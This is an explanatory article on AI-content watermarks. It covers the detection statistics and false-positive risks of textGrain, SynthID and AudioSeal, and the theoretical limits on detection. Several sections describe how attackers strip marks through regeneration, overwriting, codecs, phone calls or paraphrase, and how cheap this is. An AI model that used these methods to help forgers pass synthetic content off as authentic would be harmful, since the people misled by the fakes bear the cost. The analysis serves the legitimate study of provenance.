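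After lighter editing, the mark is much easier to detect in a long text than in a short one. If someone replaces one token in ten at random, the approximation gives a detection rate of about 32% for 200 tokens and 97% for 1,000. *Watermarks Without Verification* found that some of Claude's users called the mark useless because it was so easy to remove, while others called it inescapable. The effect of text length partly reconciles these complaints. Anthropic says that replacing every word will remove the mark completely but that light editing probably won't. The claim about light editing is more likely to hold for a long report than for a short email.

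Paraphrase and translation replace most of the words at once. Hugging Face warns that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence, and OpenAI gives a similar warning about textGrain. A journalist who puts a chatbot's summary into her own words will remove most of the mark, even if she doesn't know it is there.

Theory suggests that textGrain is particularly weak in predictable text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, study texts of n tokens in which a fraction n^−p still carries the mark. They measure uncertainty as the chance that the next token is not the most likely one, and let it shrink as n^−q. As texts grow longer, textGrain in its default form is detectable when p + q < 1/2, and Gumbel-max when 2p + q < 1. Both methods have the same limit, p < 1/2, if the text stays unpredictable (q = 0), but in unedited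 text (p = 0) textGrain requires q < 1/2 while Gumbel-max requires only q < 1. For 10,000 unedited tokens, very roughly, textGrain stops working when uncertainty drops to 1% per token and Gumbel-max when it drops to 0.01%. These limits describe ever-longer texts and ignore constant factors, so they cannot predict the detection rate for a single essay, but they suggest that textGrain's results on psychology passages will carry over poorly to formal writing.

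### When human writing matches the key

UNU's *Provenance, Not Proof* predicts few false positives on human writing. Dao and colleagues show that this holds on average across keys, but not always for the particular key a company uses. They tested 1,000 keys for each method on large collections of unmarked text, with a target false positive rate of 1%. About one in ten green-list and Gumbel-max keys flagged more than 1.5% of ordinary web text.

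Common phrases cause this error. If a key happens to put many frequent word pairs on its green list, any text that uses those pairs scores slightly higher. More text doesn't cancel out the error, because the same pairs recur. TextGrain did better, with an average rate close to 1% and at most 4.5% of its keys exceeding 1.5% on any collection.

The largest errors came from a version of SynthID-Text. Google's researchers described a trained detector that has no formula for its error rate, so its owner sets the threshold by running it on samples of unmarked text. Dao and colleagues set the threshold using web pages and then ran the detector on human-written Python code. It wrongly flagged more than 1.5% of the samples with every key, and more than a third on average across keys. They suspect that Google uses this type of detector but could not confirm it, and a company could set separate thresholds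 for code and prose. Still, the result is a strong reason not to accept a flag on code without evidence that someone tested the detector on similar code.

For methods with an error formula, Dao and colleagues propose running the detector at a much stricter nominal rate of 0.0025%, to keep the overall risk, including the risk of having drawn a bad key, at 1%. At 1,000 tokens, this lowers detection from 98.6% to 95.3% for Gumbel-max and makes no measurable difference for textGrain. Detection would drop more in short passages, from 80% to about 19% at 200 tokens in the earlier approximation.

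### Five difficult texts

A one-line social media post may have only 30 tokens. If its words carried as much watermark signal as OpenAI's psychology passages, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would catch about 14% of watermarked posts of that length. Failing to find a watermark in a single post is therefore almost no evidence that a person wrote it. According to UNU, the EU's code of practice on marking leaves out texts under 200 tokens.

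In a mathematical proof, the notation and the previous line determine much of the wording, though the prose between formulas still allows choices, such as "hence" or "therefore". If a proof carries half as much signal per token as the psychology passages, the detection rate at 200 tokens falls from 80% to 23%, the same as for 50 tokens of psychology. The proof would need 800 tokens to reach 80% again. Qin, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested eight watermarking methods on tasks with high, medium and low entropy and found that consistent performance across all three was hard to achieve.

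Code has similar constraints, because a wrong symbol can break the program. Anthropic says comments leave more room for the mark, but a programmer can delete comments without affecting how the program runs. Repeated lines add little new evidence, and code produced the worst false positives for SynthID-Text. A watermark is therefore a poor basis for accusing a student of using a model to write a programming assignment.

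A proofread letter is also hard to detect, because only the corrections can carry the signal. Claude copies out the rest, and each copied token is nearly certain. Suppose Claude makes real choices at 20 tokens in a 400-token letter. If each choice carries as much signal as in the psychology passages, the detector would flag about 2% of such letters, hardly more than the 1% of unmarked letters it flags by mistake.

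Translation can add a watermark or remove one. If a researcher writes an article in Polish and Claude translates it into English, the English text carries a full watermark, so a detector flags it even though a person wrote the original. If Claude writes an article in English and a person translates it into Polish, the watermark disappears and the detector does not flag the translation.

### A model processed the text, but who wrote it?

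The detector measures how well a series of words fits a key. The fit depends on which words the model chose and how many plausible alternatives it had. It does not depend on who had the idea, gathered the facts or made the argument, which is what people usually want to know when they ask who wrote something. This is why Anthropic treats the watermark as a sign that a model processed the text, not that it was the author.

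If a detector has an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, a flag is 80 times as likely when Claude was involved as when it was not. But the flag does not help distinguish a passage that Claude invented from one that it translated for a human author, if the translation left as much freedom in wording. The detector would flag 80% of both, giving a likelihood ratio of 1. A longer passage or a better detector would not help, because both kinds of passage would carry the same watermark.

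A teacher or editor who needs to tell these cases apart has to look for evidence expected in only one of them. The Polish researcher could produce her original article, with notes and earlier drafts. Someone who had asked for the whole article in one prompt would find this harder, though a chatbot can write convincing drafts too. An account record of what the user pasted in and what Claude sent back would settle the matter more directly.

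## Watermarks in images, video and speech

An image has far more room for a watermark than a short text does. A 200-token answer involves only 200 choices of token, some of them nearly forced. A 512 by 512 pixel image stores three colour values per pixel, or 786,432 numbers, and viewers won't notice a slight change in any of them.

Suppose a secret key raises half of these numbers by one step, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and lowers the other half by one. A detector adds up the numbers the key should have raised and subtracts those it should have lowered. The mark contributes 786,432 to the result, and the picture's own light and dark areas add noise. If the picture's values typically vary by 50 steps, the noise has a standard deviation of 50 × √786,432, or about 44,000. The signal is then almost 18 standard deviations above the average for unmarked pictures, while OpenAI's results for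 200-token passages correspond to only about 3. Even a tenth of the picture would leave a signal of 5.6 standard deviations, provided its position in the original was known.

That condition is hard to meet. If someone trims a single column of pixels from the left edge, the detector adds and subtracts the wrong numbers, and the signal vanishes even though the picture looks the same. Modern systems use neural networks trained to find the mark after changes like this.

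Sound has less room than pictures but still plenty. Five seconds of speech at 16,000 samples per second contain 80,000 numbers.

Some images, such as logos in flat colours, have almost no room for a watermark because nearly any change would be visible. Rijo's *Explaining SynthID* (2026) reports that Google does not watermark such images.

### Marks added to a finished file

One way to mark a picture is to alter it after the generator has finished, as SynthID's image watermark does. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks that Google DeepMind trained for this. The encoder takes a picture and returns a copy that looks the same but carries the mark. The decoder takes any picture and returns a score, which is high if it detects the mark.

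During training, a program edits marked and unmarked pictures at random, for example by cropping or compressing them, and adjusts both networks until the decoder can still tell them apart. With f for the encoder, g for the decoder, x for a picture and τ for a random edit, the goal is to minimise the average of

loss(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + loss(g(τ(x)), unmarked), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here d measures the visible difference between the original and the marked copy, and ε is the largest difference the designers will accept. A larger ε makes the mark easier for software to detect but also more visible. The mark can also carry a message, called the payload, which might identify a model or a business customer. A longer payload worsens this trade-off. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, fits 136 bits into a 512-by-512 image.

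To test whether people could see the marks, the team asked raters to look for flaws in marked and unmarked pictures. It collected 10,000 ratings for each system. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws, and StegaStamp, an older research system, added the most.

The encoder doesn't need to know how a picture was made, so one system can mark the output of all Google's models, or of another company's, such as OpenAI's. Google can improve the decoder at any time, but it can't change the mark in a picture that is already online, so a weakness in an early encoder stays in every picture that encoder marked.

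### Marks planted in the starting noise

The other main approach adds the watermark before the image exists. A diffusion model, the most common type of image generator, starts with a grid of random numbers and removes noise from it step by step, guided by the user's prompt, until an image emerges. The grid has 16,384 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, and 65,536 in the larger Stable Diffusion XL, according to *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025).

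The software ordinarily draws these starting numbers at random. To add a watermark, it uses a secret key to set each number's sign and still draws its size at random. To check a picture, the detector runs the model backwards to estimate the starting numbers, then counts how many of their signs match the key. The estimate always contains errors, but the detector can tolerate many of them, because a match on only 52% of 16,384 signs is already 5 standard deviations above chance.

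With a suitable code, no practical computation can distinguish marked starting noise from ordinary noise without the key. The mark therefore need not reduce image quality, whereas an encoder always alters the picture slightly.

The disadvantage is that the mark depends on the generator. A company with ten different models might need ten detectors, and each has to run a model backwards. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *VideoMarkBench*, measured what this costs for video. VideoShield, which marks the starting noise, took almost 11 seconds to check a clip, while StegaStamp took about 1.5 thousandths of a second. Google expects platforms to check far more files than its models generate, and it chose the finished-file approach largely for such practical reasons. (A survey by Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, describes SynthID as a mark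 added during generation, but Google's own paper says that the image mark goes on afterwards.)

### SynthID and everyday edits

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. They applied 30 common edits and, in the harsher of two tests, set each edit to the highest strength they considered reasonable. They adjusted every system's threshold to give an average false positive rate of 0.1% across these edits. SynthID-O found 99.72% of the marks, and the next best system, Meta's WAM, found 83.37%.

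| Type of edit, at full strength | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour changes | 100% | 84% | 99.8% |
| Added noise | 99.96% | 100% | 100% |
| Text or logos on top | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Compression and other quality loss | 99.99% | 99% | 100% |
| Cropping, rotation and other spatial changes | 99.97% | 76% | 15–16% |
| Several edits combined | 98.06% | 56% | 27–28% |
| All edits | 99.72% | 83.37% | 67% |

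The systems differ most clearly in how well they survive spatial edits, such as cropping and rotation. StegaStamp withstands noise and compression, partly because its mark is strong enough to see, but it usually fails when someone crops or rotates the picture.

Google chose the edits and developed SynthID with them in mind, while the other systems' designers had prepared for different edits. The gap between 99.72% and 83.37% therefore probably overstates SynthID's advantage on edits that nobody prepared for. The 99.72% figure is still strong evidence that the mark survives normal sharing, since the tested edits cover most of what a phone or a social media app does to a picture.

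Reading the payload is harder than detecting the mark. After the edits at full strength, an average of two or three of SynthID-O's 136 payload bits were wrong (98.07% were correct). After combined edits, about 14 were wrong. An error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that a decoder can repair mistakes, could fix some of these errors, but the team tested without one.

### What a bit-accuracy figure means

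Removal studies usually report bit accuracy, the share of the hidden bits that the decoder still reads correctly. A score of about 50% means the mark is gone, because the decoder would get half the bits right by chance on an unmarked picture.

Take a mark of 48 bits. By chance, an unmarked picture matches 24 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. It matches at least 35 in 0.104% of cases and at least 36 in 0.036%, so a detector with a false positive rate of at most 0.1% has to require 36 matches. If an attack damages each bit independently, the detector still finds these shares of the marked pictures:

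| Bit accuracy after the attack | Average matches out of 48 | Marked pictures still detected |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43 | 99.9% |
| 75% | 36 | 58% |
| 60% | 29 | 2% |
| 52% | 25 | 0.09% |

At 75% bit accuracy, the detector still finds more than half of the marked pictures but misreads about 12 bits in each, so it may no longer be able to tell which model or customer a picture came from. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, 2026) notes that the error correction in several systems breaks down once bit accuracy falls below about 90–92%.

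At 52%, the detector flags about one marked picture in 1,100 and one unmarked picture in 2,800, so failing to find the mark gives practically no evidence of whether the picture ever had one.

A detector can find a longer mark at a lower bit accuracy. With 256 bits, the threshold for the same false positive rate is 154 matches, or 60%, so the detector would still find about half of the pictures after an attack that leaves 60% bit accuracy. The same attack would defeat the 48-bit mark almost every time, so bit accuracies for marks of different lengths are not directly comparable.

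These figures are calculated as if each bit a decoder reads from an unmarked picture were a fair coin toss. Gowal and colleagues warn that this is usually not true of real decoders, and recommend using a large collection of unmarked pictures to set the threshold instead.

### Deliberate removal from images

Google's test applied edits without regard to their effect on the watermark. An attacker instead looks for the change that destroys the watermark with the least damage to the picture. The attacker's success depends partly on what they have access to. In some studies, the attacker has a copy of the detector. In others, the attacker can only query the detector repeatedly, or has only the marked picture and publicly available software.

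"Erasing the Invisible", a 2024 contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested such attacks. Entrants received 300 marked images in each of two tracks. According to *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025), they knew the watermarking method but not its parameters in one track, and knew nothing about it in the other. The organisers measured how many marks a detector still found at a 0.1% false positive rate, and combined several measures of image quality into a second score. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) describes the entry that came fifth out of 65, which removed the mark from all 150 of its test images with a quality loss of 0.130 on the contest's scale. This suggests that StegaStamp offers little protection against people who know it is there.

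Keeping a watermarking method secret may not help much. Bulychev and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of eight watermarking methods had been used on an image. It was right in 88% to 95% of cases, without access to any key or detector.

The same study found that adding a second watermark can prevent detection of the first, because both rely on the same narrow range of changes that people don't see. At a 1% false positive rate, detection fell to nearly zero for five of the eight watermarks. For two others, RoSteALS and ZoDiac, it stayed above 50% whichever second watermark was added. The attack reduced quality less than half as much as the strongest earlier attacks, and it required only freely available watermarking software.

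*MARKNULL* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with no access to the detector and no knowledge of the mark. The paper tests nine research systems on 100 images each. Eight of them embed a message, and without an attack the decoders read 99.81% of the message bits correctly. Noise, blur, compression and changes in brightness or contrast lowered average bit accuracy to between 90% and 95%, while the MARKNULL attack lowered it to 53.14%. The ninth system, Tree-Ring, marks the starting noise and carries no message. The attack reduced its detection rate from 100% to 43%.

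The average of 53.14% makes the attack look slightly more complete than it was, because the results for individual marks range from 42% to 65% and those below 50% cancel out those above it. A result well below 50% is also informative, since a defender who suspects inverted bits can flip them back. The eight results were on average about 7 percentage points away from 50%, while their mean is only about 3 points away. That is still close to useless for a short message, but it might leave something to detect in a long one.

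Cao and colleagues also attacked Google's SynthID, using 20 images from its Imagen 3 model. They couldn't run the detector themselves, so they asked Gemini whether each image carried the mark. After MARKNULL, Gemini found it in none of the 20. Seven of the other eight attacks they tried did equally well. After the eighth, an older attack that rebuilds the picture with a simple compression network, Gemini still found the mark in all 20 images, which shows that the check was working. This result also fits Google's account, because Gowal and colleagues had specifically prepared SynthID for weak attacks of this type.

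Twenty successes in twenty attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. A chatbot's answer also gives less information than the detector's score, and Google might still have found weaker evidence of the mark internally. Even so, the result differs sharply from Google's own test. One of the successful attacks, UnMarker, had left the eight research marks with an average bit accuracy of 92%, so good results on everyday edits are weak evidence of how a mark will hold up against an adversary.

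A milder version of MARKNULL also removed SynthID from all 20 images. It changed the colour values by about 14 steps out of 255 on average (calculated from the reported signal-to-noise ratio), while the finished-file marks that Jiang and colleagues measured changed them by about 3. Someone comparing the two versions side by side might notice lost or altered detail, but people who see a fake online rarely have the original to compare it with, so this loss would not deter a forger. Google says it aims to make attacks from outside too expensive to run at scale, but a faster variant of this attack takes half a second per image on a data-centre graphics processor, so the cost would not deter a forger either.

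These attacks succeed for much the same reason. An invisible watermark consists of details that viewers don't need. When a generative model redraws the picture, it keeps the important content, such as faces, objects and lettering, but replaces the fine detail with its own. Whether every possible watermark has this weakness is a theoretical question.

Marks in the starting noise have another weakness. Lee and colleagues showed that a marked picture can reveal the direction of the nearest part of the detector's boundary, even if nobody can tell the picture from an unmarked one. An attacker who can work back to the starting numbers can then remove the mark with as little as a fifteenth of the distortion that random noise would need. The researchers also found that a secret rotation of the starting numbers hides the boundary. They proved that under certain conditions an attacker then does no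 better than someone adding random noise, though enough random noise still removes the mark.

Removing a watermark may leave traces. Cao and colleagues tried to recognise attacked pictures by running them through a diffusion model and measuring how much they changed. For one watermark, they caught over 90% of attacked pictures with few false alarms, but for others, attacked and untouched pictures changed by overlapping amounts. Such a trace could suggest tampering, but not which company's watermark the picture used to carry.

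### Video: repetition against recompression

A video gives the detector many chances to read the same mark. If damage reduced bit accuracy to 60%, a 48-bit mark would be almost undetectable in a single image. In a 61-frame clip with the same accuracy in each frame, a decoder that takes a majority vote across the frames for each bit would get about 94% of the bits right, provided the errors in different frames are independent.

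Recompression undermines this advantage because the errors are not independent across frames. Video codecs save space by discarding fine detail that viewers won't miss and by storing most frames as changes from neighbouring ones. If the codec damages the same bit in every frame, a vote across frames still gives the wrong value.

Jiang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They tested four watermarks on clips from Sora and two other generators. Averaging neighbouring frames, swapping them or dropping some did little harm. All four marks were more vulnerable to compression, whether of each frame as a JPEG or of the whole clip as MPEG-4. Every watermarking system began to miss marks as the MPEG-4 quality fell, but by then the picture had visibly deteriorated.

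*VideoMark* (2025), which also plants its mark in the starting noise, reports a similar pattern. The mark did well when testers swapped, inserted or dropped frames, but strong blur, resizing and compression with H.264, a very common video format, forced a trade-off between message length and robustness. The paper acknowledges that frame edits do not represent everything that happens to a video after someone shares it. The compression results matter more in practice because nearly every platform recompresses uploads.

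A video detector's reliability also depends on how it combines results from individual frames. If it flags a video when only a few frames look marked, an attacker has to remove the watermark from almost every frame to evade it, but a few frames that were doctored or look marked by chance can cause a false alarm. Requiring half the frames to look marked makes false alarms less likely but evasion easier.

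Video watermarks can also be removed deliberately. With a copy of the detector, Jiang and colleagues removed all three watermarks they tried, using changes too small to spoil the picture. They left out VideoShield because attacking it needed too much memory. With access only to the detector's output, they could still remove watermarks after enough queries, and most of the attack's improvement came within the first 100.

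*Erase the Mark, Preserve the Motion* (2026) tested watermark removal on clips from the video generators HunyuanVideo and Wan2.2. Ordinary distortions worked against only a few of the marks. The study's own attack, which regenerates the footage, reduced bit accuracy to between 49.8% and 50.3% for all three marks designed for video. This is so close to the 50% expected by chance that even a message of several hundred bits would be undetectable.

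Cao and colleagues' faster attack left VideoShield with a bit accuracy of 76%. If the mark had 448 bits, as in Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, that is about 11 standard deviations above chance, and a detector would find it easily. Cao and colleagues' slower attack reduced the bit accuracy to 47%, but it also lowered an automatic quality score from 0.66 to 0.57. The clips had only 16 frames at 256 by 256 pixels, so attacking a minute of high-definition footage would take much more computation.

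A mark in a video's images is also not evidence about its soundtrack. According to Rijo, Google marks the two separately, and Gemini can report, for example, a mark in the audio between the tenth and twentieth seconds and none in the images. That result would suggest a real video with synthetic speech laid over part of it.

### Speech, codecs and telephones

Audio marks also usually rely on an encoder and a decoder trained together. Meta's AudioSeal adds a faint signal to the sound wave and can show which part of a recording carries it. *AudioMarkBench* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared three systems and found AudioSeal the most robust. The study used 20,000 clips of up to five seconds from each of two collections and rated the sound after each edit from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as good. All three marks held up well against echo, changes of speed and filters that cut high or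 low frequencies, as long as the speech still sounded good.

The watermarks did not survive some codecs. Opus, which many internet calls use, removed them while the sound quality stayed above 3. So did EnCodec and SoundStream, two neural codecs that turn speech into a compact code and then resynthesise it. At 16 kilobits per second, the lowest rate in the test, Opus keeps one bit for every 16 in an uncompressed recording (assuming 16-bit samples). It uses those bits for what listeners can hear, and the watermark is designed to be inaudible.

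Liu and colleagues attribute this to the designers not having trained their systems on these codecs. That can't fully explain it, because *SoK* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025) lists EnCodec among the distortions used to train AudioSeal. Training does seem to help with Opus. *StreamMark* (2026), which describes a mark intended for headsets and online meetings, reports that more than 99.89% of the mark's message survived Opus, and 87.26% survived MP3 compression at a very low 8 kilobits per second. But StreamMark isn't built to resist removal. It is "semi-fragile", which means that its designers want it to break when someone manipulates the speech with AI.

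A traditional telephone line carries frequencies from roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, while a recording with 16,000 samples per second can hold frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. If a mark is spread evenly over all frequencies, the line removes about 61% of it. By the square-root rule, the remaining signal is about 62% as strong relative to the noise as before. Narrow bandwidth alone should therefore weaken a good mark without destroying it, which agrees with the filter results. A real call also adds a speech codec and background noise, which weaken the mark more than the narrow bandwidth does.

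Liu and colleagues found that when noise was added, their detectors missed more watermarks in women's voices than in men's. Detection also differed between languages.

Many recordings are also played aloud and re-recorded, as when someone plays a cloned voice from a laptop into a phone or films a television. The loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all change the sound, and echoes spread the mark out in time. Wen and colleagues tested nine audio marks with published code against 22 types of distortion in 109 variants, including playback at different distances and through different devices. None of the marks withstood every distortion, although their designers had not claimed that they would survive re-recording.

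Wen and colleagues also used voice conversion, in which a model generates a new recording of the same words. This has much the same effect as redrawing a picture. The recording can keep the speaker's voice, but the model isn't designed to reproduce the watermark. None of the 22 attacks required access to the watermarking system.

After 10,000 queries to the detector, Liu and colleagues could remove the other watermarks and keep good sound quality, but removing AudioSeal still left the speech sounding poor. With a copy of the detector, they removed every watermark without spoiling the sound.

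*LambdaMark* (2026) reports that a simpler change, a phase shift, cut AudioSeal's detection accuracy to 52%. A phase shift changes the timing of a sound's frequency components, and the altered audio had a quality score of 3.4. AudioSeal correctly passed all the unmarked clips, which made up half the test, but found only 4% of the marked ones. WavMark, another of the systems Liu and colleagues had tested, found 18%. LambdaMark's own detector found all of them, though its developers ran the comparison and chose the distortions.

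A phone call can remove the watermark from a cloned voice, so a fraudster who imitates a chief executive over the phone may not need any of these attacks.

### Which medium keeps a mark best

Image watermarks survive ordinary handling best. SynthID-O scored 99.72% on everyday edits, the highest result in any of these tests. Video watermarks come second. Repeating the mark across frames makes up for lost or shuffled frames, but strong recompression weakened every mark that Jiang and colleagues tested. Speech watermarks come last because calls and re-recordings are common and can remove a mark unintentionally. Newer marks such as StreamMark may narrow this gap, at least for online calls.

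The order is different for deliberate removal, and the evidence is thinner. Attackers with no access to the detector have removed at least some marks in every medium, so the ranking mainly reflects how much effort removal takes. Video is probably the hardest, because the attacker has to clean nearly every frame without making the picture flicker, and the detector can pool frames to recover a partly removed mark. Images are easier, because removal takes half a second per image and loses only a little detail, although a few research marks withstood some attacks. Speech is the easiest, because a codec that people already use for calls can be enough to remove the mark, and the result still sounds good.

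## Can every watermark be removed or forged?

The attacks on images, video and speech defeated particular watermarks, and a better design might have withstood them. But Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark while preserving the content's quality, even without knowing the key or the watermarking method.

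The theorem applies to strong watermarks, defined as those that nobody with realistic computing power could remove without spoiling the content. It doesn't rule out weak watermarks, which only have to survive a specified set of changes, such as a limited number of edited words.

### The impossibility argument

A student who wants to hand in a chatbot's essay undetected needs only an unmarked essay that would get the same grade, and its text can differ from the original. Zhang and colleagues assume that she can judge whether a changed version answers the prompt at least as well as the original. They also assume that she can make small random changes, and that some minimum share of these keep the quality as high as before. Finally, they assume that a series of such changes can lead from any good essay to any other, and that after enough of them the result no longer depends on the starting essay.

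The student makes a change, keeps it if the essay is still good enough, undoes it if not, and repeats. The key influenced the original essay, but it doesn't influence her changes or her judgements. After enough changes, the essay is effectively a random draw from all the good essays, unrelated to the key, just as the order of a well-shuffled deck is unrelated to its original order. A detector with a low false positive rate seldom flags text unrelated to its key, so it will seldom flag this essay.

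In the simplest version of the theorem, the attack succeeds with a probability of about (1 − f)/2, where f is the detector's false positive rate, or about 45% when f is 10%. The probability is halved because the premises need to hold only for essays of at least median quality, and the marked essay may fall below that. If the premises hold for almost all marked essays, the probability approaches 1 − f, which is the probability that an unmarked essay passes the detector.

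The number of changes the student has to try is at most proportional to T/p, where T is the number of successful changes needed to make the starting point irrelevant and p is the share of attempts that succeed. With T = 1,000 and p = 1/2, she needs about 2,000 attempts. The theorem gives no value of T for real essays or pictures, and if T is large enough, the attack takes too many attempts to be practical.

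Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 200-token news articles from Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model. For the green-list watermark, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and GPT-4 judged the original texts only slightly better. Unmarked text averages 0, so the attack stopped well before its output became independent of the original text. A z-score of 1.6 is almost exactly the threshold for a 5% false positive rate, so a detector set there would probably still have flagged about half of the altered articles. The quality scores also cover only the articles on which the attack succeeded. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can weaken a watermark a lot before the quality of the text drops, but it doesn't demonstrate the complete independence in the theorem.

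It also showed that an attacker can use a model far weaker than Llama to propose the changes. When that model wrote whole articles alone, GPT-4 rated Llama's version much better in all 40 comparisons.

### How well the premises hold

Judging quality is easiest for short, ordinary content. An attacker can judge a paragraph, a picture or a ten-second voice message herself, and software can do so thousands of times. For text, she could ask the marked model to grade each version, since she needs only the grade and a mark in the reply doesn't matter. For pictures, Zhang and colleagues used a model trained on people's preferences. After 100 small changes, the evidence for both image watermarks they tested was on average too weak to count as a detection at a 5% false positive rate. They wrote in 2023 that asking a general-purpose model for a grade worked only for text, but they expected this to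 change as models improved.

Checking takes more work when mistakes are hard to find. Changing one figure in a 50-page audit report may contradict a table 30 pages later, so a careful judge has to reread the whole report after every change. A report 100 times as long as an essay needs roughly 100 times as many changes, and each check covers 100 times as much text, so the attack requires about 10,000 times as much checking. Video has the same problem, because a change that looks fine in one frame may cause a flicker or break an object's movement a second later. With a medical scan, the attacker may need a radiologist to judge whether the altered image is still plausible.

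Loosely worded text can be changed in many small ways without losing quality. An image generator can repaint one patch of a picture, and a voice model can resynthesise a word or two of speech. Exact content, such as code, allows fewer of these changes. Renaming a variable on one line breaks a program until every other occurrence is renamed too, so an attacker who changes one word at a time can't get from one working version to the other without breaking the program along the way. The theorem allows changes of any kind, so a tool that renames every occurrence at once would solve this problem, but only if someone has built one. For a language with few speakers, the only good tool for changing text may be the watermarked model itself.

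The need for exact wording gives a watermark only limited protection, because a watermark depends on the model having a choice of words. Zhang and colleagues point out that when a prompt has only one right answer, an attacker can't change it, but the company can't watermark it either. A watermark in a contract has to rely on wording that the model could have chosen differently, and an attacker can change that wording too. The attacker's difficulty is finding out which changes won't harm the contract.

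The argument is therefore strongest for things like a picture of a senator in hospital or a voicemail in a cloned voice, and weakest for long documents that must be exact, which allow enough variation in wording to hold a watermark but make every change laborious to check.

### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit that applies to every possible detector, including those that look for forensic traces. The limit depends on the total variation distance, TV, between AI text and human text. TV is the largest gap, across all properties a text can have, between how often a property occurs in AI text and how often it occurs in human text. If the word "quietly" occurs in 30% of AI texts and 10% of human ones, and no other property separates them better, TV is 0.2. TV is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically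 identical and 1 if they never overlap.

The limit applies to the detector's AUROC, the area under the curve that plots its detection rate against its false positive rate as the threshold moves. AUROC equals the probability that a random AI text gets a higher score than a random human text, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The limit is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The limit follows from the definition of TV. "The detector flags this text" is a property, so the detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. The highest curve this allows runs TV above the diagonal until it reaches 100%, and the area under it is the one given by the formula. For TV = 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. With a false positive rate of 1%, a detector would then catch at most 21% of AI texts.

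Sadasivan and colleagues expected the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text to shrink as models improve, and estimated smaller distances for larger versions of GPT-2. Commercial detectors do not seem to be held back by this yet. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram and GPTZero flagged no human passages and missed at most 18% of the passages in which a model imitated an author. Since the detection rate minus the false positive rate cannot exceed TV, TV for such passages was probably at least 0.8.

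The limit mostly doesn't apply to watermarked text. A company that watermarks its text deliberately makes it differ from human text, so the total variation distance (TV) between the two can be close to 1 even if the text reads exactly like a person's. Paraphrasing shrinks the difference again.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a detector often has more than one text to work with. If the same source wrote n independent texts, the distance between an AI collection and a human one approaches 1 exponentially as n grows, provided the two kinds of text differ at all. The number of texts needed for a given AUROC grows in proportion to

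(1/TV²) × ln(1/(1 − AUROC))

so halving the distance quadruples the number. As an illustration, suppose 60% of a bot's posts have some property and 40% of people's posts do, which makes TV 0.2. A detector that counts this property has an AUROC of 0.60 for one post, about 0.93 for 25 posts and over 0.99 for 100.

In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the second text added as much independent evidence as the first, a normal approximation would predict only about 0.81, so something else in the setup probably helped. The mathematical point doesn't depend on this result, and detection also improved with length in their other tests.

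The reply helps a platform examining an account with hundreds of posts, as long as AI wrote all of them, but it does little for a teacher with one essay. A longer essay provides more evidence, but its sentences share a topic and a style, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that this dependence increases the amount of text needed for detection.

### What cryptographic schemes guarantee

Cryptographers state exactly what a watermark should guarantee, then try to prove it by assuming that certain computations are infeasible. Christ, Gunn and Zamir designed a text watermark this way in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). No feasible computation can distinguish the marked model from the unmarked one without the key, however many prompts a user tries. A detector with the key finds the mark in any passage that has enough entropy, and has a negligible chance of flagging text written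 independently of the key.

Undetectability is a stricter requirement than preserving the model's probabilities in a single answer. According to *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025), neither the green-list method nor Aaronson's scheme meets it.

The undetectable scheme begins each answer with ordinary random choices. Once these contain enough entropy, it uses the words so far and the key to mark the rest. A short or predictable answer never reaches that point and stays unmarked. No undetectable scheme can avoid this, because Christ and colleagues proved that if a scheme marks answers with t bits of entropy or less, someone can detect the watermark with a number of queries that grows exponentially with t. For 10 bits, that could mean thousands of queries, and for 100 bits, more than anyone could make.

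They also proved that any undetectable mark can be removed, although their attack takes many requests. A patient user might, for example, exploit the gap for short answers by requesting a text a few words at a time.

Their detector needs an unbroken stretch of the original words. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, avoid this requirement by using an error-correcting code that looks like random noise to anyone without the key. The model uses the code in place of its usual random numbers, so each bit of the text tends to match a bit of the code.

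The key describes many small groups of positions. In the code, the bits in almost every group add up to an even number, while in unrelated text only about half the groups do. Suppose each group has five positions. If 10% of the bits are wrong, about 66% of the groups still have even sums, and if 25% are wrong, 51.6% do. With 10,000 groups, 51.6% is still about three standard deviations above chance. Wrong bits can come from later editing or from places where the model's probabilities outweighed the code. Predictable text has more of these places, so it leaves less room for edits.

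Christ and Gunn proved that a watermark in a long and unpredictable enough text survives cropping and random replacement of any fixed share of the text's bits below one half. If the text repeats few words, the watermark also survives random deletions. The proof assumes that finding certain hidden patterns in noisy data is infeasible. It describes what happens as texts get longer, so it doesn't establish how many words a real detector would need after someone has replaced a third of them.

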